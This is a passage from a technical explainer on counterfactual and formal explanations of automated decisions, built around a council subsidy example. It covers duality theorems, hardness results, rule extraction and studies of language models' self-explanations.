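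Offering diverse counterfactuals is also the usual way to handle ties. If the scoring model gave income the same weight as savings, 0.25, Ben would score −3.25. He could then reach 0 by raising either amount by 13,000, or each by 6,500, and these options would be equally near when distance is the sum of the changes. An organisation that reports only one of them is choosing for Ben, and Barocas and colleagues point out that it may choose in its own interest. For example, a lender could describe the changes that lead to a loan at the interest rate that earns the lender the most.

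Showing more counterfactuals reduces that power but reveals more of the model. In Ben's case, anyone who knows that the model is a weighted sum of income and savings needs only two counterfactuals to find its entire boundary between grants and refusals, which is the straight line through the two altered cases. Firms that want to protect their models therefore have a reason to show only a few.

### The case for counterfactuals

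Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals because they avoid having to explain a network with millions of weights to a layperson. A single counterfactual reveals little of a trade secret, and it can help Ben see what mattered, dispute the decision or do better next time. The search above is fastest when it can follow the model's gradients, but evolutionary methods, which recombine altered cases and keep the best ones, need only the model's outputs.

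*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) compares counterfactuals with feature attribution methods such as SHAP. It defines an explanation as a set of features where resetting all of them to preset values, such as the population average, reverses the decision, but resetting only some of them does not. The paper argues that importance weights cannot show which sets of features meet this definition.

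Card payments illustrate their argument. One system flags a payment if it comes from abroad or from a casino. Another flags it only if both are true. Both systems flag a payment from a foreign casino, and SHAP, applied to the decision, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 in both. But to clear the payment, both features would have to change under the first system, while changing either one would be enough under the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a case in which a feature has a weight of zero even though changing it alone reverses the decision.

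Another problem is that SHAP is usually applied to the model's score rather than its decision, so a feature can have a large weight without affecting the decision. In one example, the feature with the largest weight has no effect on the decision because the other features already put the score past the threshold.

They found the same pattern in records of 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature for each of four refused applicants. The first applicant had six counterfactual sets. Asking for an average amount would have been enough for approval, but an average income would have helped only when combined with another change, such as a longer credit history. The fourth applicant had fifteen sets, and the only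 one shared with the first applicant was the loan amount by itself.

They then allowed only the fourth applicant's loan amount and income to vary. Resetting either one was enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, approval required resetting both, but the SHAP weights stayed at 0.5 each.

This is a strong argument against using weights to tell people what would have changed a decision, but not against using them to describe a score, which is what they were designed for. The counterfactual sets also depend on the choice of preset values. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the overall average with the value expected for similar approved applicants, the first applicant's loan amount dropped out of the explanation, because similar people had asked for similar amounts. The only remaining reason was an income $32,568 lower than expected. Applicants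 also can't learn from a preset value how small a change would have been enough.

### When following the advice fails

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, but in practice changing one feature usually changes others. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who is told only that a higher income would have helped may move to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job to zero and can lead to another refusal. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise increases both income and time in the job, and so may need a smaller raise than the increase given in the explanation. Applicants who are not told that time in the job matters cannot plan for either outcome.

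Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They argue that counterfactuals also help people find errors in their data, and correcting a mistyped income does not alter the recorded length of employment. They add that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience. The first argument works for checking a file, but it does not help someone about to change jobs, which can change both income and length of employment. Mothilal and colleagues filter out suggestions that break known causal constraints, such as getting a higher degree while becoming younger, but someone has to know the constraints and write them down.

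Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always offer advice that works whatever else happens. They consider explanations that contain only new values, each different from the person's current one, and require that every case with those values gets a different decision. For some cases, including Ben's under the council's original rules, no such explanation exists. Ben already lives in the area, so "resident" cannot be among the new values, and no change to his savings would help him if he moved away. Advice to Ben therefore has an unstated condition that he stays in the area.

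A counterfactual can identify a change that would work but still be bad advice. Barocas and colleagues doubt that explanations of a real credit model would ever recommend earning less, but a means-tested subsidy is designed to favour lower incomes. "With an income 10,000 lower, you would have got the subsidy" is a true explanation of Ben's refusal, though he would be foolish to act on it. Restricting the search to changes people can and should make avoids such advice, but it can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something they cannot change, such as race, and leave them believing that the outcome was under their control.

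Acting on advice also takes time, and the model may change in the meantime. Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Suppose Ben reduces his savings to exactly 14,000, which would bring his score to 0, but the council has since retrained its model, which now starts from 4.8 instead of 5. His score is −0.2, so the council refuses him again. The closest counterfactual is especially likely to fail after retraining because it lies on the decision boundary.

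One reply, which Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues, is that the law should make the lender honour a counterfactual as a promise, even if the new model would produce a different decision. That protects the applicant, but the lender has to make some loans it now considers too risky. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes a technical reply, which is to look for a change that would work under every plausible version of the model. If the council expects the starting number to stay between 4.5 and 5, Ben should reduce his savings by 6,000 instead of 4,000. The extra 2,000 protects him only against the changes the council foresaw.

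### Why the closest case is hard to find

A *strong counterfactual* is provably the closest case that the model decides differently, while a *weak counterfactual* is any case that it decides differently. If a search found that Ben would have got the subsidy with savings 9,000 lower, that would be true, but savings 4,000 lower would have been enough. The difference also affects how much a counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model. According to Günther and colleagues, every practical implementation returns weak counterfactuals, because its search heuristics find a close case without proving that no closer one exists.

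Their claim is slightly too broad, because exact answers are feasible for simple models. The overview by Artelt and colleagues lists efficient algorithms for single decision trees and for simple weighted sums like Ben's scoring model. For neural networks and for ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models, finding an exact answer is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem. Such an algorithm would also efficiently solve many other problems that researchers have worked on for decades without finding an efficient method.

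Finding a nearly optimal counterfactual is also hard. Artelt and colleagues consider the combined penalty for missing the target and moving away from the original case. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a penalty within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum, unless efficient algorithms exist for all those other problems too. This holds for networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and models that decide by looking up the most similar past cases.

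These theorems concern the worst case and yes-or-no inputs. Artelt and colleagues say that how hard the problem is for continuous features such as income is largely unexplored, and that heuristic answers are often useful. They suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one. That may well be enough for Ben, provided the council does not tell him that 9,000 is the smallest change that would have worked. A computer can also try every combination when there are very few features, but ten features with ten values each already give ten billion cases.

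### Counterfactuals from language models about their own decisions

When a language model makes the decision, asking it what would have changed its answer can be an unreliable substitute for a search. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes struggled to produce such a counterfactual. When they did produce one, their decision on the altered case was often not the one the counterfactual was supposed to lead to.

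Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how far language models' own counterfactuals were from the closest ones. They gave seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, three prediction tasks with two to four features each: whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, so collecting a model's prediction for every case let them find the closest counterfactual exactly. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested its answer in a fresh conversation.

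When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, but they made larger changes than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals changed the prediction, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million in the house price task, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, fewer than 3% of answers matched a closest counterfactual.

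When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes too small to alter the prediction. In the income task, the share of answers that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. An applicant who followed such advice would often still be refused. No model found a closest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four cases every time, so poor arithmetic does not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The traces compared distances correctly but treated the decision as some other model's, and none addressed what the model itself would predict. Instructing the model to consider its own prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that training gives models no incentive to predict their own behaviour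 in a separate conversation.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open-weight models from two families to edit texts, such as film reviews, so that the model's own classification of the text would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured whether an edit worked and how much of the text it preserved, but could not compare it with the smallest edit that would have worked. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025, so neither study covers the newest models.

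Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a more convincing explanation can be less accurate. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's decision less often.

If a council used a language model and the model's explanation was that it would have granted Ben the subsidy with savings 4,000 lower, the council could test this directly by submitting the altered application in a new conversation. A few repetitions would be wise, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. Checking that no smaller change would have worked would require another search, with many more runs.

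## How are the reasons for a decision related to the changes that would reverse it?

The complete list of reasons for a decision and the complete list of minimal changes that could reverse it can each be worked out from the other. This holds for any model that gives each case one decision, so it applies to both the council's four rules and a neural network. But a single counterfactual reveals only a little of either list, and neither list contains the rules that produced the decision.

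### Exact definitions

We write *v* for the applicant's case and κ for the model, so κ(*v*) is the decision. The features for Ana and Ben are residence, income, disability benefit, savings and being a pensioner. To keep the example small, we record income and savings only as above or below their limits.

A set *A* of features is sufficient if fixing those features fixes the decision:

```
κ(x) = κ(v)  for every case x that has v's values on A
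```

A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of this kind, which means that it would no longer be sufficient without any one of its features. The literature also calls it an abductive explanation, or AXp. A set *B* can reverse the decision if changing only features in *B* can lead to a different result:

```
κ(x) ≠ κ(v)  for some case x that has v's values outside B
```

A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of this kind. The literature calls it a contrastive explanation, or CXp.

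| | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | {income, disability benefit}, {savings, pensioner} | {income, savings}, {income, pensioner}, {disability benefit, savings}, {disability benefit, pensioner} |
| Ben | {savings, pensioner} | {savings}, {pensioner} |

Ana's refusal has two sufficient reasons. She does not have low means, and she has high savings without being a pensioner. She has to remove both reasons to get the subsidy, so each of her contrastive sets contains one feature from each. Residence is not in the table because living in the area never counts against an applicant.

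A contrastive set lists features but not their new values. Ben's {savings} becomes a counterfactual only when someone adds a figure, such as 16,000. "Minimal" means only that no feature in the set is superfluous. All four of Ana's pairs are minimal, although a distance measure might rank one as closer than the others.

### The duality theorem

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the list of sufficient reasons and the list of contrastive sets determine each other. Each sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, and each contrastive set is a minimal set that contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

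Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every reversing set, and this follows from the definitions alone. Suppose a sufficient set *A* and a reversing set *B* had no feature in common. Some change to *B* alone would reverse the decision. But that change would leave all of *A* as it was, and *A* guarantees the original decision, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose a set *A* meets every contrastive set but is not sufficient. Then some case has *v*'s values on *A* and a different decision. The features on which that case differs from *v* are all outside *A*. Changing them can reverse the decision, so they include a contrastive set that *A* does not meet, which contradicts the assumption. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that meet every contrastive set, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. The other half of the theorem follows in the same way, because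 changing a set of features can reverse the decision exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues give a shorter proof that builds on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. The statements "Ana has these five feature values" and "the council does not refuse her" contradict each other. A sufficient reason is a minimal group of her values that is enough to keep the contradiction, and a contrastive set is a minimal group whose removal ends it. Researchers already knew that these two kinds of minimal group are related in this way.

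Ana's lists match the theorem. A set without income must contain both savings and pensioner to meet {income, savings} and {income, pensioner}. A set without disability benefit must contain the same two features to meet the other two pairs. So any set that meets all four pairs contains {savings, pensioner} or {income, disability benefit}, which are her two sufficient reasons.

The theorem also helps catch mistakes, including one in the 2020 paper. The paper's running example is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The person skips long texts, and reads short ones if they start a new thread or have a known author. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason, "by inspection" of the tree. If that were right, changing the thread alone would reverse the prediction, because {new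 thread} would share a feature with every sufficient reason. But the prediction stays the same because the author is known. The missing reason is {short, known author}. The mistake does not affect the theorem, but it shows how easily a second reason can be overlooked, even in a tree with four features.

### What one counterfactual reveals

Suppose Ana receives one counterfactual: "With an income of 20,000 and savings of 16,000, you would have got the subsidy." If she also knows that neither change would have been enough alone, she can infer from the theorem that there are at least two sufficient reasons, one that includes her income but not her savings and one that includes her savings but not her income. She still can't tell that her income mattered only because she has no disability benefit, or that her savings mattered only because she is not a pensioner. If the council's file is wrong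 about her disability benefit, she can't tell that the error is worth correcting.

More counterfactuals would help, but Ana needs all four contrastive sets to identify her reasons. If she were missing only {disability benefit, savings}, she could mistake {income, pensioner} for a sufficient reason, because it contains a member of each of the other three pairs. The set isn't sufficient, since a non-pensioner with Ana's income would get the subsidy if they had disability benefit and low savings, a change that only the missing pair describes.

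Auditing a model by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the decision changes also fails in Ana's case. None of the five single changes gets her the subsidy. An auditor who concluded from this that neither her savings nor her income mattered would wrongly rule out both grounds for the refusal. By the theorem, changing one feature can reverse a decision only if that feature belongs to every sufficient reason, and Ana's two sufficient reasons have no feature in common.

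When a decision has more than one sufficient reason, a counterfactual can hide discrimination. If a lender's model refuses everyone of a certain nationality and everyone with a low income, it will still refuse a low-income applicant of that nationality when an auditor changes only the nationality. Wachter and colleagues warned that race can matter to a decision even though a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, and this is one way that can happen. To detect such discrimination, an auditor has to change features in combination or start with applicants who have only one ground against them.

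Changing part of a sufficient reason may leave the decision unchanged, because the decision may have independent grounds. Ana's savings belong to one of her sufficient reasons, but lowering them doesn't change her decision. Minimality guarantees only that *some* applicant who shares the rest of the reason gets a different decision. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) overlook this in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, which uses the rule languages described earlier to compute reasons for the decisions of trained models. They remark that changing any part of a sufficient reason changes the output. Their program for single trees doesn't rely on this remark. It looks for a largest set of conditions that can vary freely without affecting the decision, and takes the remaining conditions as the reason.

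### Building a rule out of counterfactuals

One successful example is enough to show that changing a set of features can reverse a decision, but showing that a set is sufficient for the decision requires ruling out every exception. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) gives the example of a dataset of business reviews with 34 features, where a typical explanation uses ten. If every feature has *N* possible values, trying every change to ten features takes *N*¹⁰ runs of the model, while checking a rule that fixes ten features takes *N*²⁴, because the other 24 can vary.

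They avoid this by using a counterfactual search to check the rules, since a rule guarantees refusal exactly when no counterfactual satisfies it. Each condition in their rules uses the applicant's own value as its limit, as in "income at most 500" or "at least 4 open accounts". They prove a theorem much like the one above: every counterfactual breaks at least one condition of any rule that guarantees refusal. Otherwise, the model would approve a case that satisfies the rule, and the rule would not guarantee refusal.

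The method builds up a rule from nothing. For Ben it could go like this:

1. The search finds that he would get the subsidy with savings of 16,000. That case breaks the condition "savings at least 18,000", so the condition goes into the rule.
2. The search looks again, but only at cases with savings of at least 18,000. It finds that Ben would get the subsidy as a pensioner, so "not a pensioner" goes in too.
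3. The search looks at non-pensioners with savings of at least 18,000 and finds no one who would get the subsidy, so the rule is complete.

When a search returns several counterfactuals, the method adds a minimal group of conditions such that each counterfactual breaks at least one of them. For Ben, the resulting rule is that the council refuses every non-pensioner with savings of 18,000 or more, which is true, but the actual limit is 16,000. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that using the applicant's own values can make a rule narrower than the one the model follows.

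The last step is only as reliable as the search for exceptions, since failing to find one does not prove that there is none. Geng and colleagues tested a greedy version of the method on four datasets. With decision trees for credit card default and census income, they found no exceptions to its rules and no superfluous conditions. With neural networks, they found exceptions to 1% of the rules for credit risk and 23% of those for business reviews, though the second figure comes from only 100 cases. They attribute the exceptions to the counterfactual tool, which sometimes missed counterfactuals that existed. They used the same tool to check the finished rules, so the true rates could be higher.

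On the census data, the same check found exceptions to about 87% of the rules produced by the Anchor system. Anchors need to hold only with high probability, so an exception doesn't necessarily make one invalid, but people should not read an anchor as a sufficient reason.

### Conditions on a path that no reason needs

A small decision tree seems to need no such methods, since anyone can follow the path from the top to the decision. Here is the council's policy as a tree:

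```
resident?
├─ no: refuse
└─ yes: income at most 20,000?
   ├─ yes: savings over 16,000?
   │  ├─ no: grant
   │  └─ yes: pensioner?
   │     ├─ yes: grant
   │     └─ no: refuse                ← Ben
   └─ no: disability benefit?
      ├─ no: refuse                   ← Ana
      └─ yes: savings over 16,000?
         ├─ no: grant
         └─ yes: pensioner?
            ├─ yes: grant
            └─ no: refuse
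```

Ben's path contains four conditions: he is resident, has a low income, has high savings and is not a pensioner. Only his high savings and not being a pensioner are needed to guarantee the refusal. A letter that listed all four would give his low income as part of the reason for refusing him, even though it counts in his favour. Ana's path includes one unnecessary condition, residence, and leaves out her savings.

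*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the shortest reason is half as long as the path. The tree identifies orchids of the genus *Cattleya* from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot starts from the side of an older one. For a plant with all four features, the path tests all four. But fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are sufficient, and so is the combination of one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth.

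Marques-Silva (2022) argues in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that even models people consider interpretable need formal explanations, because paths through a decision tree can be arbitrarily redundant. This is right if the question is which facts guaranteed the decision. But a redundant path still accurately records the tests the tree applied, and someone checking whether the program ran correctly would want all of them.

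### Which list is harder to compute?

Audemard and colleagues list every contrastive set for a decision tree by going through each path that ends in the other decision, noting the tests on which the applicant differs from it, and keeping the minimal sets. The council's tree has four paths to a grant, and Ana has four contrastive sets, one for each path: income and savings, income and pensioner, disability benefit and savings, and disability benefit and pensioner. The method takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, so it is practical even for large trees.

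Finding one sufficient reason is also easy. One can go through the conditions on the applicant's path and drop each one if the remaining conditions still guarantee the decision. For Ben, this removes residence and income. For Ana, it removes residence and leaves {income, disability benefit}. This method cannot find her other sufficient reason, {savings, pensioner}, because those features are not on her path.

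Listing all the sufficient reasons can be impractical because a tree can have exponentially many for a single case. Finding the shortest one is also NP-hard. Audemard and colleagues trained trees to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. The median image had over 7 million sufficient reasons but only 61 contrastive sets, and no image had more than 106 of these sets. In principle the 61 sets determine all 7 million reasons, but the full list would be too long for anyone to read.

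They therefore suggest summaries that a computer can produce quickly, such as which features appear in every sufficient reason and which appear in at least one. One image had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. Six features appeared in all of them, and 94 appeared in at least one. By the duality theorem, those six are exactly the features that could each reverse the decision if changed alone. Ana's summary would list no features that appear in every reason and four that appear in at least one, so she would at least learn that the decision has more than one ground.

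### Same decisions, different rules

The definitions of both lists mention only cases and decisions. If the council rewrote its program without changing any decision, every applicant would keep the same sufficient reasons and contrastive sets. For example, it could replace its four rules with these:

```
a  subsidy  ←  resident, income at most 20,000, not savings over 16,000
b  subsidy  ←  resident, income at most 20,000, pensioner
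c  subsidy  ←  resident, disability benefit, not savings over 16,000
d  subsidy  ←  resident, disability benefit, pensioner
```

The justification structure for Ben's refusal would look quite different:

```
no subsidy for Ben
├─ rule a fails: savings over 16,000
├─ rule b fails: no evidence of pensioner
├─ rule c fails: no evidence of disability benefit
└─ rule d fails: no evidence of disability benefit
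```

The concepts "low means" and "excluded" have disappeared. Being a pensioner is now one more way to qualify instead of an exception to an exclusion. The new tree also includes disability benefit twice, although that benefit belongs to none of Ben's sufficient reasons and getting it would not have helped him. The tree is still faithful to the program, because rules c and d fail at that condition.

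The same effect appears in two versions of the donkey program by Eiter and colleagues. In the version described earlier, being old is one of the conditions for the sale. In the other, every donkey is either sold or a musician, and a separate rule forbids selling a donkey that is not old. Both versions allow the same two outcomes for the 25-year-old donkey. But under the definition that xclingo uses, the only reason for the sale in the second version is that the animal is a donkey, because age appears only in the prohibition and xclingo's graph does not include prohibitions.

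Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets leave out intermediate concepts, exceptions, rule names, and the order in which the program applied the rules. They also require a value for every feature, so they do not distinguish a fact recorded as false from a missing fact.

For some purposes this is an advantage. Ana's tree from s(CASP) showed only one of her two grounds, depending on the order of the conditions, whereas her sufficient reasons always include both. But if Ben wants to look up the provision that excluded him, or argue that it does not cover his kind of savings, he needs the justification structure.

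### Counterfactuals that state their conditions

A contrastive set guarantees only that some change to its features reverses the decision if everything else stays the same, so advice based on it has unstated conditions, such as Ben's staying in the area. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes an explanation that includes these conditions. It gives the features to change, their new values, and a "support", the features that must keep their current values. The new decision is then guaranteed even if every other feature varies.

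For Ben, the explanation would be: "With savings of at most 16,000 you will get the subsidy, as long as you still live in the area and your income is still at most 20,000." It makes no difference whether he becomes a pensioner or starts to receive disability benefit. This explanation lists old values as well as new ones, so it avoids the limit that Amgoud and Cooper proved for explanations that list only new values.

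To compute the support, the method first finds a contrastive set and new values for its features that reverse the decision. It then looks for a sufficient reason for the new decision that includes all the changed features. The paper proves that such a reason always exists. The other features in that reason are the support. For Ben's grant with lower savings, the sufficient reason is {residence, income, savings}, so the support is residence and income.

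Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets, using ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks. It finished for every decision, taking a median of half a second for the ensembles and less for the networks. They also tried listing all the closest cases with a different decision, which is how the philosophers Stalnaker and Lewis would understand the counterfactual. On the ensembles, the listing took more than five minutes for 428 of the decisions, and one decision had 17,697 closest cases.

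The guarantee did not usually require larger changes. For the ensembles, the new explanations changed no more features than DiCE's counterfactuals in 87% of cases. The researchers also computed a sufficient reason for each of DiCE's counterfactuals. In 23% of these, the reason left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so the person would have got the new decision without that change.

The share of features that can vary freely under the guarantee depends on the model. It averaged 58% for the ensembles and 17% for the networks. In 22% of the network cases, no feature could vary, so the explanation covered only a single altered case. Choosing the new values more carefully raised the networks' average to 22% and reduced the share of cases where nothing could vary to 12%. The networks had at most 1,121 adjustable weights, so these results are weak evidence about large networks. Retraining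 can invalidate the guarantee.

### When the rules may change too

Everything so far has kept the rules fixed and varied the facts. With a rule-based system, one can also ask which rule prevented a different outcome. In 2023, Eiter and others published a framework for questions of the form "why this and not that?" about answer set programs. They illustrate it with the donkey example.

Suppose the manager adds a rule that no donkey over 21 may be a musician. The 25-year-old donkey can now only be sold, and someone asks why the manager sold it instead of making it a musician. The framework looks for a program in which the donkey is a musician and is not sold. This program has to keep as many of the original rules as possible, and may add only facts from a list that the user has approved. If the facts about the donkey are fixed, the answer has three parts:

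- The rules behind the sale are that the manager sells old donkeys that are not musicians, and that a donkey over 10 is old.
- The rule that could have made it a musician is that an unsold donkey is a musician.
- The rule to remove is the new age limit for musicians.

A contrastive explanation leaves out any rule that supports both the actual outcome and the one the user expected. Mallinger (2025), in *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, gives the example of a program that labels a bird a crow when the user expected a magpie. The user doesn't need to be told that it is a bird. Mallinger built a tool in which the user enters the actual and expected results. In tests on puzzles such as sudoku, it performed well on small and medium-sized problems.

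If Ben's facts are fixed, the framework would identify rule 4 of the council's original program, which excludes him. Without that rule, rules 1 and 2 would give him the subsidy. If the rules are fixed instead, the framework would change a fact, adding "pensioner" if that is on the approved list and otherwise deleting "savings over 16,000". These two changes correspond to his two contrastive sets.

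Ana's case is harder because deleting rule 4 would end her exclusion, but no deletion could establish that she has low means. With her existing facts fixed, the framework can explain her refusal only if the approved list includes an addition such as "low means" or "disability benefit".

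## What does an explanation of one case tell us about other cases?

People often use the explanation of one decision to predict others. The council's scoring model refuses Ben the subsidy with savings of 18,000 but would grant it with 14,000. Suppose that nobody outside the council can see the formula. Ben's neighbour has the same income and savings of 10,000, so if he hears Ben's counterfactual, he will probably expect to get the subsidy. Ben may reason the same way and reduce his savings to 10,000 to be safe. Neither of them can draw this conclusion from the counterfactual unless he also knows that the model is fairly simple. Much the same is true of SHAP values and most anchors.

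### Ruling out patterns of decisions

Günther and colleagues make this precise by defining when an explanation is *informative*. They start from what the recipient already knows, which they represent as a class *F* of models that the organisation might be using. Learning the decision on one case, *x*₀, narrows this class, and learning the explanation narrows it again:

```
F_predict  =  models in F that give the same prediction on x₀
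F_explain  =  models in F_predict for which the explanation is also true
```

We can draw a random sample of other cases and list every combination of predictions that each class of models could give on them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the list for F_explain is shorter, meaning that the explanation rules out a combination that the first prediction alone allowed.

Suppose Ben knows that the model refuses everyone whose savings are above a certain limit, but doesn't know the limit. He can then learn from the counterfactual whether his neighbour qualifies. His refusal alone shows that the limit is below 18,000, but it could be 9,000, in which case his neighbour would not qualify. The counterfactual shows that the limit is at least 14,000, so the neighbour must qualify.

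The definition is about patterns of predictions rather than models because almost any explanation rules out at least one model. Günther and colleagues give the example of a gradient, the rate at which a model's score changes with each feature. A decision tree's score is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is nearly always zero. If Ben learns that the gradient is zero in his case, he can rule out trees that jump at exactly 18,000. But a tree that jumps slightly to one side of 18,000 could make the same predictions for everyone else in the sample, so he has learned nothing about their predictions.

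### Two models that share Ben's counterfactual

Without Ben's background knowledge, the same counterfactual is compatible with very different models. Compare the council's scoring formula with a second model that agrees with it except that it refuses everyone with savings below 12,000:

| Applicant with an income of 15,000 | Scoring formula | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, savings 18,000 | refuse | refuse |
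| Ben's counterfactual, savings 14,000 | grant | grant |
| The neighbour, savings 10,000 | grant | refuse |

A learned model could behave like the second model if, for example, its training data contained few people with low savings and most of them had been refused for other reasons, though nobody would write such a model as a policy. Günther and colleagues give an example in which the same counterfactual is true of a shallow decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, but a very small further change to the input can change the forest's decision back.

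Their theorem on counterfactuals has three parts. The first is that weak counterfactuals, which are any cases decided differently, are never informative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep. The same holds if it could be any continuous function, or any differentiable one. For any sample of applicants and any pattern of decisions on them, a deep enough tree can give each applicant a tiny leaf of their own, with one more leaf for Ben and one for his counterfactual. This tree refuses Ben, grants the counterfactual and still produces the chosen pattern, so the counterfactual rules out no pattern of decisions on the sample.

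The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so a random applicant almost never matches the counterfactual exactly. If every feature were a yes-or-no answer, some applicants would match it, and we could infer their decisions from the counterfactual, but no one else's.

The second part is that weak counterfactuals become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. A tree that asks each applicant at most *K* questions has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If the counterfactual needs a leaf of its own, fewer are left for complicated patterns elsewhere. A tree that asks two questions has at most four leaves, so among applicants with Ben's income it cannot combine his refusal and his counterfactual with a grant at 17,000, refusals at 15,000 and 13,000, and a grant at 10,000, which would take six. But it can still refuse the neighbour, by refusing everyone above 16,000 and everyone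 below 12,000. An explanation can therefore be informative without answering someone's question. A tree that asks 20 questions can have over a million leaves, so a counterfactual that uses up one of them is only technically informative. Günther and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much information an explanation carries.

For continuous functions, the recipient can draw conclusions about other cases if they know the counterfactual's score and a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose the council guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.25 for each 1,000 of total change in income and savings. If it gives Ben a counterfactual with savings of 10,000 and a score of 1, then everyone whose income and savings differ from that case by less than 4,000 in total must also get the subsidy. The counterfactual with savings of 14,000 is the easiest for Ben to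 reach, but its score is exactly 0, so the same calculation guarantees nothing about anyone else.

The third part is that strong counterfactuals are informative for all these classes, however complex the model. If the council can prove that savings of 14,000 is the closest case with a different decision, then the model must refuse everyone closer to Ben than that. If distance is the sum of changes, this covers everyone whose income and savings differ from his by less than 4,000 in total. It doesn't tell the neighbour his own decision, because both models in the table have the same strong counterfactual for Ben but decide the neighbour's case differently.

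A partial proof of closeness is not enough. The council might show that 4,000 is the smallest change to any single feature that would have changed the decision. That would not settle the decisions for applicants who differ from Ben in both features, as almost all do. Günther and colleagues report that every relaxed definition they tried was uninformative for complex classes.

### Gradients, SHAP values and anchors

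Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. *Uninformative* means that the explanation rules out no pattern of predictions.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function or any polynomial | gradients are limited and change only gradually |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
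| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | | the model is a tree of any depth |

The gradient of the council's formula is −0.1 for income and −0.25 for savings. If Ben knows that the score is a weighted sum, he can work out the whole formula from these two numbers and his own score. But if the score can also fluctuate slightly around a weighted sum, by amounts too small to matter for most applicants, the gradient at Ben's case may describe only the fluctuation.

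The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from Ben. In its standard form, it depends on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact value with his. Few other applicants have savings of exactly 18,000. A deep tree can treat the cases that share a value with Ben's differently from all others, then offset the effect on the average elsewhere. The result holds even for models that add up a separate score for each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Ben would learn what savings of 18,000 contribute to his score, but not what savings of 17,000 would contribute.

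For anchors with exceptions, the definition seems too strict for practical purposes. It classes them as uninformative because any particular applicant might be an exception. But if the model refuses 95% of the applicants an anchor covers, a randomly chosen one has a 95% chance of refusal, however complex the model is. That is useful to know even though it doesn't determine the outcome for any particular applicant.

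### When feature attribution is no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether attributions can answer simple questions about a model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score. They study methods with two properties. *Completeness* means the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case.

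A model with savings as its only feature shows why completeness causes trouble. Completeness makes the attribution for savings equal Ben's score minus the average score, so if his score is −1 and the average is 0.5, the attribution is −1.5. These numbers don't determine whether slightly lower savings would raise or lower his score, because the scores of applicants far from Ben can bring the average to 0.5 in either case.

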